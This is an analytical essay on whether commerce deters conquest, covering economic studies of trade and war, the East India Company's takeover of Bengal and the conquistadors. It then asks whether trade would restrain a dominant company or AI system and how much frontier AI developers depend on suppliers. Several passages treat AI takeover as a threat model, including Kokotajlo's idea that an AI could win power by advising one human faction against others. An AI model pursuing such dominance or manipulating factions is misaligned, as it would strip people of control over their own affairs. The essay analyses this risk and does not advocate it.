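States have often been able to seize what they could otherwise buy, so their history tests whether commerce restrains force. Montesquieu thought it did, arguing in 1748 that trading nations come to depend on each other because one has an interest in buying and the other in selling. Immanuel Kant predicted in 1795 that a spirit of commerce incompatible with war would eventually spread to every nation. On the eve of the First World War, Norman Angell argued that economic ties had made war between great powers too costly, according to *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS. Realist scholars of international relations reply that a state that needs foreign goods is vulnerable and may use force to secure them.

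### What war does to trade

Trade can deter war only if fighting interrupts it. The economists Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor found that between 1870 and 1997, trade between enemies fell by 85 percent during a war, while trade with countries outside the war fell by 12 percent. Both took about ten years to recover. *Trade policy in the shadow of war* (Thoenig, 2024) reports their estimate that the Second World War cost the countries that fought it the equivalent of a permanent 6.6 percent loss of GDP. They put the cost of lost trade at 2.5 percent.

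Smaller conflicts damage trade less. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) covers conflicts since 1950, including many in which states displayed force without using it. Trade between the two sides fell more than 35 percent below its normal level and took about 17 years to recover. If the gap closed evenly, the total loss would be about three years' worth of normal trade.

Some critics think a temporary loss of trade can't deter much. Losing three years of trade is a large but limited loss, and a government that expects to gain territory permanently may accept it. States also keep trading with their enemies during wars. In *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies*, Grinberg (2021) argues that the more two economies depend on each other, the more reason they have to do this, and concludes that trade is unlikely to deter war between highly interdependent states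 such as America and China. That conclusion seems too strong, given how much trade the world wars destroyed. But the more of their trade two governments expect to keep during a war, the less the fear of losing it can restrain them.

### Separating cause from coincidence

Trade and war have had no consistent relationship over the past two centuries. In Thoenig's figures, trade expanded in the late nineteenth century while states fought often, and both trade and conflict declined between the world wars. After 1945 trade grew quickly and conflicts became rarer. Trade grew even faster after 1990, but the number of conflicts per pair of countries did not clearly fall.

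Comparing pairs of countries gives more data but has its own problems. Neighbours trade more than distant countries and also have more to fight about, such as borders. Friendly governments sign trade agreements and rarely fight, so peace may cause trade. Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026), in *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, provide evidence that this effect is large. They estimate that worsening relations over the past decade have put about $334 billion of trade at risk, half of it between America and China. Jackson and Nei (2014), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, note that even careful studies linking trade to peace had found correlations without proving causation.

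The correlation also depends on how researchers measure it. *The Trading Peace*, a textbook chapter, tests it on data from 1950 to 2014 as a teaching exercise. In the first test, pairs of states that depended more on each other's trade fought less, but the result could have been due to chance. In the second, pairs that traded at all fought more than pairs that didn't. Only the fourth test gave a clear result in favour of trade. The chapter calls this procedure "p-hacking", meaning trying different methods until one gives the answer the researcher wants. The tests leave out several standard controls, so they are weak evidence against the theory, but they show how easily a researcher could produce either result.

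*The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of causation by using a change that had little to do with any two countries' relations. From the 1960s, long-range jets and dedicated cargo planes made air freight much cheaper, which helped some pairs of countries far more than others. A ship from Lithuania to Iraq travels about 14,000 kilometres through the Suez Canal, while a plane flies less than 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so planes changed little for them.

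The study covers pairs of countries from 1962 to 2014. It uses the air and sea distances between them to estimate how much each pair's trade grew because flights became cheaper, then tests whether the pairs that gained more trade this way had fewer military conflicts. Friendship between two governments could explain the result only if it happened to grow in step with the difference between their countries' air and sea distances.

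Doubling trade in this way reduced the chance of military conflict by roughly 30 percent, and the conflicts that did occur were less intense. Governments were also less likely to see each other as threatening rivals. The largest effects were in East and Southeast Asia, including China, South Korea and the Philippines. CSIS reports that a second test gave the same result. It used the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which suddenly shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia. Christopher Meissner, one of the study's economists, co-wrote the CSIS commentary.

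The method's most serious weakness is that planes also carry people. If cheaper flights reduced conflict because more diplomats, students and relatives visited one another, the method would wrongly attribute the effect to trade. This worry is realistic because Soderlund (2020) found evidence that shorter flights increased trade mainly by making it cheaper to meet in person. The test with Soviet airspace does not solve this, because passengers used the shorter routes too. Planes can also carry troops and weapons, which might make distant wars easier to fight and hide part of trade's benefit.

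Even if the estimate is right, it comes mostly from pairs of countries with a long detour by sea between them, and the effect may differ for neighbours such as Germany and Norway. Still, this is the best evidence so far that trade itself makes conflict less likely, because the older studies were much less able to rule out that friendship caused both the trade and the peace.

### Trade with one partner and trade with everyone

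A country can open up to trade with the whole world without becoming more dependent on any one partner. Martin and colleagues think this explains why globalisation did not bring the peace that many people expected. In their model, two governments negotiate over a dispute. Each knows more than the other about how well it would do in a war, and exaggerates its chances to get a better deal. The more both sides would lose from a war, the more room there is for a deal despite the bluffing, and the less likely the talks are to fail.

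Trade between two countries makes war between them more harmful to both, but less so if they also trade with many others. A country that buys all its imported steel from its neighbour would lose all of those imports in a war with that neighbour. If it buys equal amounts from the neighbour and nine other countries, it would lose only a tenth, which it could probably replace.

They tested the model on conflicts between 1950 and 2000 in which states displayed force, used it or fought a full war. For countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, they estimated the yearly chance of conflict in 2000 and what it would have been with 1970 trade levels.

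| Level of trade | Yearly chance of conflict |
|---|---|
| Actual levels in 2000 | 4.46% |
| Trade with each other back at its 1970 level | 4.81% |
| Trade with the rest of the world back at its 1970 level | 3.41% |
| Both back at their 1970 levels | 3.67% |

Growing trade between neighbours made conflict between them less likely, but their growing trade with the rest of the world raised the risk by more. Together, the two changes increased the risk by 21 percent. The effect was much smaller for countries further apart, and almost zero beyond 2,000 kilometres.

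Two other economists, Jong-Wha Lee and Ju Hyun Pyun, disagree about the second effect. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, they report that openness to world trade also promoted peace over the same half-century. They argue that a country at war with one partner loses business with others, who prefer to deal with peaceful countries. Glick and Taylor found a 12 percent fall in trade with outsiders, which supports this argument, but their data include both world wars. Martin and colleagues found almost no such fall after 1950.

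Attempts to repeat the 2008 study have also had mixed results. Morelli and Sonno (2017), in *On Economic Interdependence and War*, combined the two kinds of trade into one measure, the share of a pair's total imports that the two countries buy from each other. Pairs with a higher share fought less, especially if they were close together. But Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, used data from 1976 to 2014 and found the original pattern only when comparing trade and conflict in the same year. The pattern disappeared when Ito used trade from four years earlier, as the original study did to reduce the risk of mistaking effect for cause. Ito also found errors in one of the variables that the original study used to separate cause from effect, and got no clear result after correcting them.

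There is fairly good evidence that trade between two countries lowers the risk of war between them, but the effect of their trade with the rest of the world is uncertain. If Martin and colleagues are right about that effect, a diversified economy is safer from its suppliers but has less reason to keep peace with any one of them. An actor that trades with everyone could then attack its partners one at a time, losing only a small part of its trade each time. Their model also implies that globalisation makes a war against everyone less likely, because such a war would cut off all trade at once. They could not test that prediction, which is the one most relevant to dominance.

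The result also depends on the model's assumption that one country's goods can partly replace another's. Martin and colleagues point out that if a factory needs parts from several countries to make anything, more trade with the rest of the world might reduce the risk of war, because a country that attacked one supplier would get less use out of what it bought from the others.

### Who bears the loss

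Rulers decide whether their countries go to war, and they may lose little themselves when trade stops. Ito argues that voters in a democracy can remove a government that fights an important trading partner, while an authoritarian government has less reason to listen to its citizens. Ito's estimates fit this explanation. Between two democracies, more trade went with fewer disputes. The effect was about a quarter as large between a democracy and an authoritarian state, and Ito found no clear effect between two authoritarian states.

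The effect is small even for democracies. Ito's estimates imply that doubling their trade lowers the yearly chance of a dispute by about 0.03 percentage points. The average chance across all pairs of countries was about 0.44 percent, so this is a cut of around 8 percent, much less than the 30 percent that Feng and colleagues found. The proportional cut would be larger if democracies have fewer disputes than average.

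Shared supply chains had a stronger effect. Ito measured how much the two countries used each other's products to make their own exports. Doubling this measure relative to GDP lowered the chance of a dispute between democracies by about 0.12 percentage points, more than three times the figure for trade as a whole. This supports the idea that the division of labour restrains states more than ordinary trade does, but most of the effect again disappeared between authoritarian states.

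Private ownership may matter for a similar reason. Morelli and Sonno describe work by McDonald, who found that countries with low trade barriers and few state-owned firms were more peaceful. Private businesses there would lose money in a war and have the means to oppose it, and the government controls fewer resources to fight one.

These findings weaken the case that trade protects against a company or an AI system that wants to dominate. Voters cannot remove it, and if it owns its factories outright, it has no independent business owners inside it who stand to lose customers. The people who control it could also let others bear most of the loss, as the Portuguese Inquisition did.

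### Weapons and concessions

Trade can change how heavily states arm even if they never fight, because the side with the larger army can demand more in negotiations. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Interstate Conflict and International Trade*, study this kind of rivalry. In a simple model of it, two countries claim an oil field worth *R* and divide it in proportion to the size of their armies. Each unit of army costs *c*, which is what the soldiers could have produced as workers. If both countries choose the army that serves them best, each one's size is

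*R*/(4*c*)

If *R* is 100 and *c* is 1, each country keeps an army of 25. If trade doubles what workers can earn by making exports, *c* rises to 2 and each army shrinks to 12.5. But trade may also raise the price of oil. If *R* triples to 300 while *c* doubles, each army grows to 37.5. So trade reduces arming when it makes peaceful work more valuable, and can increase it when it makes the disputed resource more valuable.

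The record since 1960 suggests that the first effect has usually been stronger. Thoenig shows that military spending fell as a share of world output while trade rose. But the end of the Cold War also cut military spending, so trade may explain only part of the fall.

A stronger state can also get what it wants without a war, if the weaker one gives in. In the oil-field model, a country with nine tenths of the military power takes nine tenths of the oil while the two sides remain at peace, which would count as a success in statistics on war.

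Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, find a conflict between peace and independence in American trade with China. America has grown more dependent on Chinese products and markets over thirty years, so it now has more to lose in a dispute with China. Reducing that dependence would let America concede less, but might make escalation more likely because both sides would have less to lose. Trade can therefore prevent wars partly by making one side more willing to yield. That saves lives, but it offers little protection against an actor that seeks obedience without war.

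### The wars of 1914 and Ukraine

The First World War is the best-known case against Angell. Europe's great powers fought one another after decades of growing trade. *Did globalisation cause the First World War?*, a review in Engelsberg Ideas, points out that this trade had also caused friction.

Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, studied pairs of countries from 1870 to 1938, a period with 270 military disputes and 14 wars. She found that pairs with extensive economic ties were more likely to have disputes, and that the ties had no effect on the chance of war. Peace was most likely when the two sides depended on each other about equally. But Martin and colleagues point out that Barbieri did not control for distance, so some of the link between trade and disputes may exist because neighbours trade more and have more disputes. Fourteen wars are also too few to reveal a moderate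 effect of trade on war.

Defenders of commercial peace reply that the First World War began among the less economically interdependent states of Eastern Europe. In a 2011 draft, *Economic Interdependence and the First World War*, the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu found that crises among these states had regularly turned violent in the decades before the war, while the highly interdependent powers had usually settled theirs without bloodshed. They argue in *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012) that, to make their alliances believable, Western powers gave more control over events to eastern allies with little economic reason to avoid a fight.

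This reply explains where the war began, but even on this account trade failed to keep the interdependent powers out of it. Trade helped them settle their own quarrels, but their alliances outweighed it once others had started fighting. So 1914 does not refute the claim that trade lowers the risk of war between two partners, but it counts heavily against relying on trade to stop a general war.

Russia's war against Ukraine is a harder case, since the two were close trading partners. In 2012 Russia took 25.7 percent of Ukraine's exports and supplied 32.4 percent of its imports. The conflict that began in 2014 reduced these shares to 9.9 and 13.1 percent by 2016, according to research that Thoenig summarises. Russia was still Ukraine's largest trading partner.

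Trade between Russia and Ukraine had fallen sharply by the full invasion in 2022, but the ties were still strong in 2014, when they failed to prevent Russia's first invasion. Unequal dependence explains this failure better than the loss of trade does. Russia's economy is many times larger than Ukraine's, so the same trade made up a much smaller share of Russia's income. Vladimir Putin also had little to fear from voters.

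Ito calls the 2022 invasion irrational. If so, it shows a limit of theories that assume leaders weigh gains and losses correctly. A leader who expects an easy victory may ignore trade that a long war would destroy. The risk to Russia's much larger trade with the rest of Europe also did not prevent the attack. Europe's need for Russian gas may even have led Russia's leaders to expect a weaker response.

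### What states expect from future trade

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that current trade affects the risk of war less than leaders' expectations of future trade do. A state that depends on foreign oil and expects to go on buying it has good reason to keep the peace. If it expects its suppliers to cut it off, the same dependence gives it a reason to seize the oil while it still can.

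Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a state gains 10 a year from trade as long as it continues, but would lose 15 a year if its partner cut it off, because it has closed its own farms and mines. It expects a war to leave it 2 a year worse off. If *q* is the chance that trade continues, peace is worth

10*q* − 15(1 − *q*)

which is better than war only if *q* is above 0.52. If the state has become more dependent and a cut-off would cost 40 a year, *q* must be above 0.76. Greater dependence therefore makes peace more fragile unless the state is also more confident that trade will last. If it were certain that trade would continue, it would choose peace in both cases.

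Copeland examined 40 cases involving great powers between 1790 and 1991. Economic ties had almost nothing to do with about ten of them. In almost all of the other thirty, Copeland found that an explanation based on expectations about trade fit the events. The realist theory fit about a third, and the older theory that trade makes war expensive fit only about a tenth.

Morelli and Sonno object that Copeland's cases are all conflicts, which is unfair to the older theory. If trade prevents wars by making them expensive, its successes are the crises that never became serious, which Copeland's list leaves out. Gartzke adds that all arguments from opportunity cost are about the future, because a state can't save trade it has already lost. On this view, Copeland's focus on expectations is less original than it seems.

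Both criticisms are fair, but neither refutes the main point, which is that the current volume of trade can be a poor guide to the risk of war if either side expects that trade to end. Pursuing self-sufficiency is therefore dangerous even before anyone achieves it. If a company or state is visibly building robots to replace its suppliers, they can expect to lose its business. The suppliers then have a reason to act while they still have some power over it, and it has a reason to prepare for that.

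### From average risk to the worst case

A 30 percent reduction in risk is valuable but far from a guarantee of peace. Two neighbours with the 4.46 percent yearly risk that Martin and colleagues estimated would have about a 90 percent chance of at least one military conflict in fifty years, if the risk stayed the same and each year was independent. By Feng and colleagues' estimate, doubling their trade would reduce the yearly risk to about 3.1 percent, which would lower the fifty-year risk to about 80 percent. Reducing the fifty-year risk to 10 percent would take nearly 400 times as much trade, even if every doubling worked as well as the first.

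Most of these conflicts are far less serious than a full war, and countries usually recover from them, whereas they could not recover from permanent dominance.

None of these samples includes a state that could have defeated all the others. Even the strongest states had rivals that could do them great harm, and after 1949 more than one state had nuclear weapons. The studies therefore measure how much trade restrains an attacker when war is already dangerous for it. They can't show how much restraint would remain if the attacker were almost certain to win with little harm to itself.

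In Ito's data, a country became more likely to use force against another as its economy grew relative to the other's. A doubling in relative size went with an increase of about 0.04 percentage points in the yearly chance of force, roughly a fifth of the average. By the same estimates, two democracies would have to double their trade more than three times to offset this. The result is only a correlation, and it concerns differences between ordinary states, but it suggests that growing inequality can cancel out the effect of a large increase in trade. Most of these studies don't cover the most extreme cases of inequality between trading partners, such as the conquests by European trading companies, because they happened before 1950.

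## What happened when trading partners were very unequal in force

In the 1490s European sailors reached America and found a sea route around Africa to India. In Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith called these the two most important events in recorded history. He thought trade between distant parts of the world should benefit everyone, but that terrible misfortunes had wiped out all the gains for the peoples of Asia and America. He blamed an accident of timing. When the Europeans arrived, their "superiority of force" was so great that they could "commit with impunity every sort of injustice".

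Smith hoped that these peoples would grow stronger, or the Europeans weaker, until mutual fear made them respect one another's rights. He thought that only such fear could restrain independent nations, and that trade was most likely to create it because trade spreads knowledge and inventions. In this version of the catch-up claim, trade protects the weak by making them stronger. Smith did not expect the gains from trade to restrain a partner still far ahead in force.

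### From buying cloth to collecting taxes

The English East India Company, founded in 1600, bought Asian goods to sell in Europe. Kaushik Roy points out in *The Hybrid Military Establishment of the East India Company in South Asia* (2011) that the company was a minor power in South Asia in its first century and repeatedly lost battles. Around 1700, about 40 percent of its cargo from Asia came from Bengal, mostly textiles and raw silk, according to Om Prakash in *From market-determined to coercion-based*. Bengal's weavers had many buyers to choose from. Dutch merchants reported in 1700 that nobody could force the weavers to do anything any more, and that a buyer who refused to accept this would lose the cloth to competitors. If an official was especially tyrannical, the weavers might move away in large numbers.

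Marshall (1996), in *The Origins of British Empire in India*, describes how the East India Company gained power. Its employees also traded for themselves, mostly with money borrowed from Indians. Huge numbers of merchants and craftsmen moved to Calcutta, the Company's town in Bengal, where Bengal's ruler, the Nawab, could not easily tax them. Trade made his subjects richer but tied some of the wealthiest to a foreign company.

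Until the 1740s the Company kept only a few hundred soldiers in each of its main towns. Then war with France brought in many more, and the British and French began supplying troops to rival princes in southern India in return for a share of their tax revenue.

In 1756 the Company rejected an ultimatum from a new Nawab, Siraj-ud-daula, who then captured Calcutta. Robert Clive retook the town and defeated him at Plassey in June 1757 with about 900 European and 2,000 Indian soldiers. Clive won largely because of a plot within the Nawab's court. The Jagat Seths, bankers who managed the Nawab's finances, had instigated it, and his general Mir Jafar betrayed him, according to a 2020 LSE Review of Books review of William Dalrymple's history *The Anarchy*. A Lowy Institute review of the same book reports that Bengali bankers paid the Company more than £4 million.

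Mir Jafar became Nawab, and the Company agreed to defend Bengal in return for a growing share of its taxes. It deposed him in 1760 and his successor in 1763. The successor found allies, including the Mughal emperor, but the Company beat them at Buxar in 1764. The following year the emperor gave the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect taxes and run the civil administration in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. The Company now ruled about 20 million people and had access to about £3 million a year in revenue.

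From then on, the Company could profit more from taxing Bengal than from trading with it. It had been importing silver to pay for its cargoes, but could now pay for them with Bengal's taxes. Suppose a cargo of cloth costs £100,000 in Bengal and £50,000 to ship, and sells in London for £200,000. The profit is £50,000 if the Company buys the cloth with its own silver, but £150,000, minus the cost of the army that collects the taxes, if it buys the cloth with taxes taken from the weavers.

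The Company also used force to lower the price of cloth. Within months of Plassey, Prakash writes, its agents were seizing cloth that weavers had made for the Dutch. It forced more and more weavers to work for it alone, at well below the market price, even though it announced in 1775 that they could deal with anyone. The Company needed weavers as much as before, but the weavers had lost the rival buyers who used to protect them, and the Company could punish any who refused.

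### Who gained from the conquest

The Company's directors in London had opposed all this. Marshall explains that they told their employees to use troops only in defence and to stay out of Indian politics, because they could not imagine commercial gains large enough to cover the cost and disruption of war. Their concern about cost had some basis. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy (2010) reports in *Rethinking the Origins of British India* that direct military spending took 81 percent of the revenue of the Company's Indian provinces in 1796–97. The British government had already had to rescue the Company from bankruptcy in 1773, after plunder and famine in Bengal.

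The East India Company's directors preferred trade to conquest, but the company conquered Bengal anyway. Its employees in India started the wars, and many took large private fortunes home. Neither the directors nor the British government gave the conquered territory back.

Smith thought the Company was also ruining its own revenue. As the ruler of Bengal, it lived mainly on land rents, so it should have wanted farmers to produce and sell as much as possible. The same reasoning leads Thompson's patient AI to tax people moderately. But the Company still thought like a merchant, and tried to keep out competitors and buy cheaply. Smith had heard of local managers who made a peasant plough up a field of poppies to raise the price of the opium the managers already had in stock.

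The managers had even less reason than the directors to care about Bengal's future. Smith wrote that each of them wanted to leave as soon as he could, and would not mind if an earthquake swallowed the country once he had left with his fortune. In Thompson's terms, the people who made the Company's decisions in India were impatient, even if the Company itself was patient. An AI system that expects its developers to replace it within a year could be similarly impatient.

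Smith didn't expect rulers to give up a conquest just because it lost money. He thought Britain got nothing but loss from ruling its American colonies, yet wrote that no nation had ever voluntarily given up a province, because doing so would hurt its pride and its governing class would lose many profitable posts.

### Indian money and Indian soldiers

Tirthankar Roy shows that the East India Company raised in India 90 percent of the money for its wars, and that its army consisted mainly of Indian soldiers under a small number of European officers. If enough lenders and soldiers had refused, the Company could not have gone on conquering. But they had no common organisation, and many had reasons to cooperate, such as regular pay or interest on their loans. An actor can therefore depend on a great many people and still dominate them, as long as they don't refuse together.

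The Company did not conquer quickly either. Roy estimates its revenue in India and compares it with that of the Peshwa, who headed the Maratha states, some of the Company's strongest rivals.

| | 1764 | 1800 | 1818 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Company's territories | £3 million | £8 million | £13 million |
| The Peshwa's territories | £4 million | £4 million | £1.6 million |

Over 54 years, the East India Company's revenue rose from three quarters of the Peshwa's to about eight times the Peshwa's. The Company's revenue doubled roughly every 25 years, so its rivals had decades to respond. This is strong evidence that trade can fail to protect people even when the dominant actor is neither very fast nor self-sufficient.

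The rivals learned from the Europeans, as Smith had hoped, but trade can spread knowledge without spreading the money and organisation needed to use it. Indian rulers hired European officers, and the southern state of Mysore made cast-iron cannon under European supervision. Roy finds that military knowledge became more equal even as the Company won more of the decisive battles. He attributes the Company's success partly to Bengal's fertile land, which yielded more tax per square mile than rival territory, and partly to centralised tax collection. Most Indian rulers paid their commanders with rights over taxes, so their own revenue kept shrinking during long wars.

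Historians disagree about how much Indians helped the Company take power. Tirthankar Roy argues that many Indians preferred British rule because they didn't trust other Indians, according to a review in Open. Marshall reports that other historians, many of them Indian, describe an armed takeover that quickly impoverished Bengal and owed little to Indian cooperation. Trade offers little protection on either account, because the Company took power either with its trading partners' help or without needing their consent.

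A united opposition might have stopped the East India Company. In 1780 its enemies destroyed one of its forces, and the Lowy Institute review suggests that they would have defeated it completely if the alliance between Hyderabad, the Marathas and Mysore had held. Instead, Indian states often helped the Company fight other Indian states.

Oak and Swamy (2012), in *Myopia or strategic behavior?*, argue that the Company's allies acted strategically, though historians usually call them short-sighted. They studied the negotiations before the Third Mysore War, which began in 1790. In 1784 the British parliament had limited the Company's freedom to start unprovoked wars, which made its promises easier to believe. The law was meant to restrain the Company, but it helped the Company expand by making it a more attractive ally. The Marathas joined the Company against Mysore, and by 1818 the Company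 had annexed much of their land too.

The British state eventually restrained the Company. Parliament demanded more control in return for the rescue of 1773 and tightened that control with the 1784 law, although men who had made fortunes in India were buying seats in Parliament. After a large rebellion in India, the government took over the Company's territories in 1858. The state could do this because it was stronger than the Company, which depended on it for warships, soldiers and money. But the Company's subjects remained under British rule until 1947. An actor with no stronger state above it would not face even this limited restraint.

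### Cortés, Pizarro and the problem of chosen cases

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses earlier conquests to argue that a small AI might take over the world with only a modest advantage. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital alone had more than 200,000 inhabitants. Cortés entered the city, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him until an uprising drove the Spaniards out. In May 1521 he returned with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native allies, and won. The Spanish later broke their treaties with those allies.

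Francisco Pizarro invaded the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He promised to come in peace, then captured the emperor in an ambush and gave orders through him. The Spanish needed another forty years to put down the last resistance.

Neither empire had been trading with Spain, so these conquests are poor tests of whether established trade restrains the strong. They are better evidence of how large an advantage a conqueror needs. Kokotajlo thinks the Spaniards' weapons were better, but not overwhelmingly so, and that experience of earlier conquests made them better at strategy and diplomacy. He imagines that an AI could similarly win by advising one group of people against others, and end up as the real ruler.

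Barnett and other readers objected that disease contributed heavily to these conquests. Smallpox killed many people in Mexico before the final assault, and the Incas were suffering from both an epidemic and a civil war. Kokotajlo at first added that such conquests might require "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew this after reading three long histories. He also points to Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and without the help of plague or civil war. This example only partly answers the objection, because Albuquerque wanted ports and did not try to conquer the empires behind them. More than two centuries later, Europeans still had little power on land in Asia outside Indonesia.

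Local allies undercut the image of a few hundred men defeating an empire even more. At most about one soldier in eighty in Cortés's final army was Spanish. Kokotajlo accepts this in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, and describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory wins allies for the next battle. A commenter replied that the native peoples were seeking their own allies against the strongest local power, and that the Spaniards at first left most local rulers in place. Cortés may have begun as one member of a coalition and only later become its master. This makes the Spaniards' military feat less impressive, but it offers little reassurance about AI, since people might also invite a capable system into their quarrels.

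Chance mattered too. Cortés and Pizarro both nearly starved, and Kokotajlo guesses that six to twelve other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and died. He argues that he didn't just pick lucky cases, because three such conquerors came from one small region within a few decades. After studying the first two, he predicted a third and found Albuquerque within about twenty minutes. This makes pure luck less likely, but he was looking for another success, so his search doesn't show how often similar attempts fail.

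The East India Company is famous because it won an empire. Swedish and Danish companies also traded with Asia and never built comparable empires. A successful conquest is enough to refute the claim that trade always protects the weaker side, and it can show how that protection fails, but not how often.

A better comparison is between the Company's weak and strong periods. While it was weak it traded, and it lost when it fought. Once it was strong, it took over. Its goods had hardly changed, which suggests that the balance of force mattered more than the gains from trade. But the Mughal empire had also broken up in the meantime, so the comparison is imperfect.

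### Why strong states now mostly trade with weak ones

By contrast, the economist Garett Jones observes that the most powerful states today could overrun many of their neighbours but trade with them instead. He takes this as evidence that a superintelligence might leave people alive. The United States, for example, could probably defeat Mexico's army, but it buys Mexican goods and does not try to occupy the country.

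The usual economic explanation is that most modern wealth comes from people's skills. A conqueror can seize a mine or a field and keep most of its value. But skilled people may flee, resist or do their jobs badly, and a war would kill some of them.

Suppose a country earns 100 a year, 70 from people's skills and 30 from land, minerals and machines. A conqueror could take all of the 30 but only a fifth of the 70, for a total of 44, and would have to spend 30 a year on the occupation. Its net gain would be 14 a year. If trade with the country is worth 20 a year to the stronger state, it does better to trade than to conquer.

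This depends on the cost of occupation as well as on skills. If robot soldiers and automated surveillance cut that cost from 30 to 10, conquest would bring in 34 a year, even though people's skills were worth as much as before. It also depends on how well a conqueror can make skilled people work. Bengal's weavers were highly skilled, but the Company still forced them to work for less than the market price. Cloth is easy to count and inspect, but an occupier would find it much harder to tell whether a reluctant engineer was holding back a good idea.

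Strong states also leave weak ones alone for reasons unrelated to skills. Kuwait's wealth is mostly oil, which is easy to seize, and Iraq seized it in 1990. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqis out the next year. Many small, resource-rich states probably survive because stronger ones would defend them, and they would lose this protection if an attacker could defeat every possible defender.

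Critics of Jones's argument reply that capable AI would remove the economic reason for restraint. If AI could do any job, wages would fall and people would live mainly on income from property, which is much easier to steal than a skill. A conqueror could also replace the population with copies of its own AI, so it would lose little if the people fled or died.

Suppose that in the numerical example, machines and land come to earn 90 of the 100 and people's skills only 10. Conquest is then worth 62 a year, three times as much as trade. It becomes more profitable than trade once machines and land earn more than 37.5. The figures are invented, and real governments have other reasons not to invade. Still, the economic restraint on conquest could weaken well before AI replaces all human work.

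A leading state might be able to dominate others without invading them. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* argues that European countries could grow richer with American AI and still lose the ability to refuse American demands for land, resources or military bases. For the near term, Leicht recommends that they join an American-led supply chain and divide the work among allies. That would give them something to withhold, but only while the United States could not easily do their part of the work itself.

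## Whether a leading actor can do without other people's work

Companies that build the most capable AI models still depend on outsiders at almost every stage. The table lists what they need, who supplies it, and roughly how long it would take to replace a supplier that refused to sell.

| Need | Main suppliers | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google with Broadcom, Amazon, AMD | Months to switch to another existing chip, perhaps two or three years for a new one |
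| Lithography machines | ASML alone, for the most advanced kind | Probably ten years or more |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel some way behind | At least four years for a new factory |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | About four or five years for a new factory |
| Electricity | Many utilities and power producers | Months to several years, depending on the place |
| Capital | Technology companies, funds, stock-market investors | Months, if other investors are willing |
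| Research staff | A few thousand specialists | Uncertain, because AI already does part of the work |

### Chips, memory and electricity

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the smallest features on chips. It had a prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made this way appeared in 2019. Reuters reported in *How China built its "Manhattan Project" to rival the West in AI chips* (2025) that a Chinese team, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced the light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

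The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about nine tenths of the world's most advanced chips. It announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024. TSMC already knew how to run such a factory, so a newcomer would probably take much longer. Memory chips are also slow to replace, since Micron began work on a factory in Idaho in 2022 and expected the first output in 2027.

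A developer with several chip suppliers may still depend on a single manufacturer. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* lists up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's chips and about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's, which Broadcom will supply from 2027 to 2031. But TSMC makes all three kinds, so a long stoppage there would disrupt the supply of all three.

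Electricity comes from many more sources. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI got a large data centre in Memphis running in about four months, partly by bringing in mobile gas turbines. But large permanent turbines come mainly from three manufacturers, and buyers often wait years for them. According to an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Anthropic has more room for error than smaller developers because it spreads its computing over several suppliers. The analyst adds that a contract for capacity does not guarantee that the data centre has its permits and power.

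The supplier that is hardest to replace may also be one of the slowest to do damage by cutting off supply. If ASML stopped selling machines, TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it has until they needed parts or repairs that only ASML provides. A power company could shut down a data centre at once, but the developer might find other electricity within a year. SpaceX, which now rents out computing in Memphis, falls somewhere between these two. InterCapital reports that either side can end SpaceX's $1.25 billion-a-month contract with Anthropic at 90 days' notice.

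### Money

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing show how much capital a leading developer now needs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts its purchase and lease commitments in early November at $895.4 billion, and reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments not included in that total. A week later the total had risen to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year from the end of September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due.

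Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It then raised a record $81.3 billion from public investors, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together, these sums would cover less than half of the payments due before the end of 2030, so the company also depends on its customers. Many of them can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

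Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI would also each lose a very large customer by cutting Anthropic off. Kahn puts Anthropic's commitments to these four suppliers alone at $389.9 billion or more. But they can't count on all of the money. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) says that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, about a quarter, is subject to conditions or rights to terminate.

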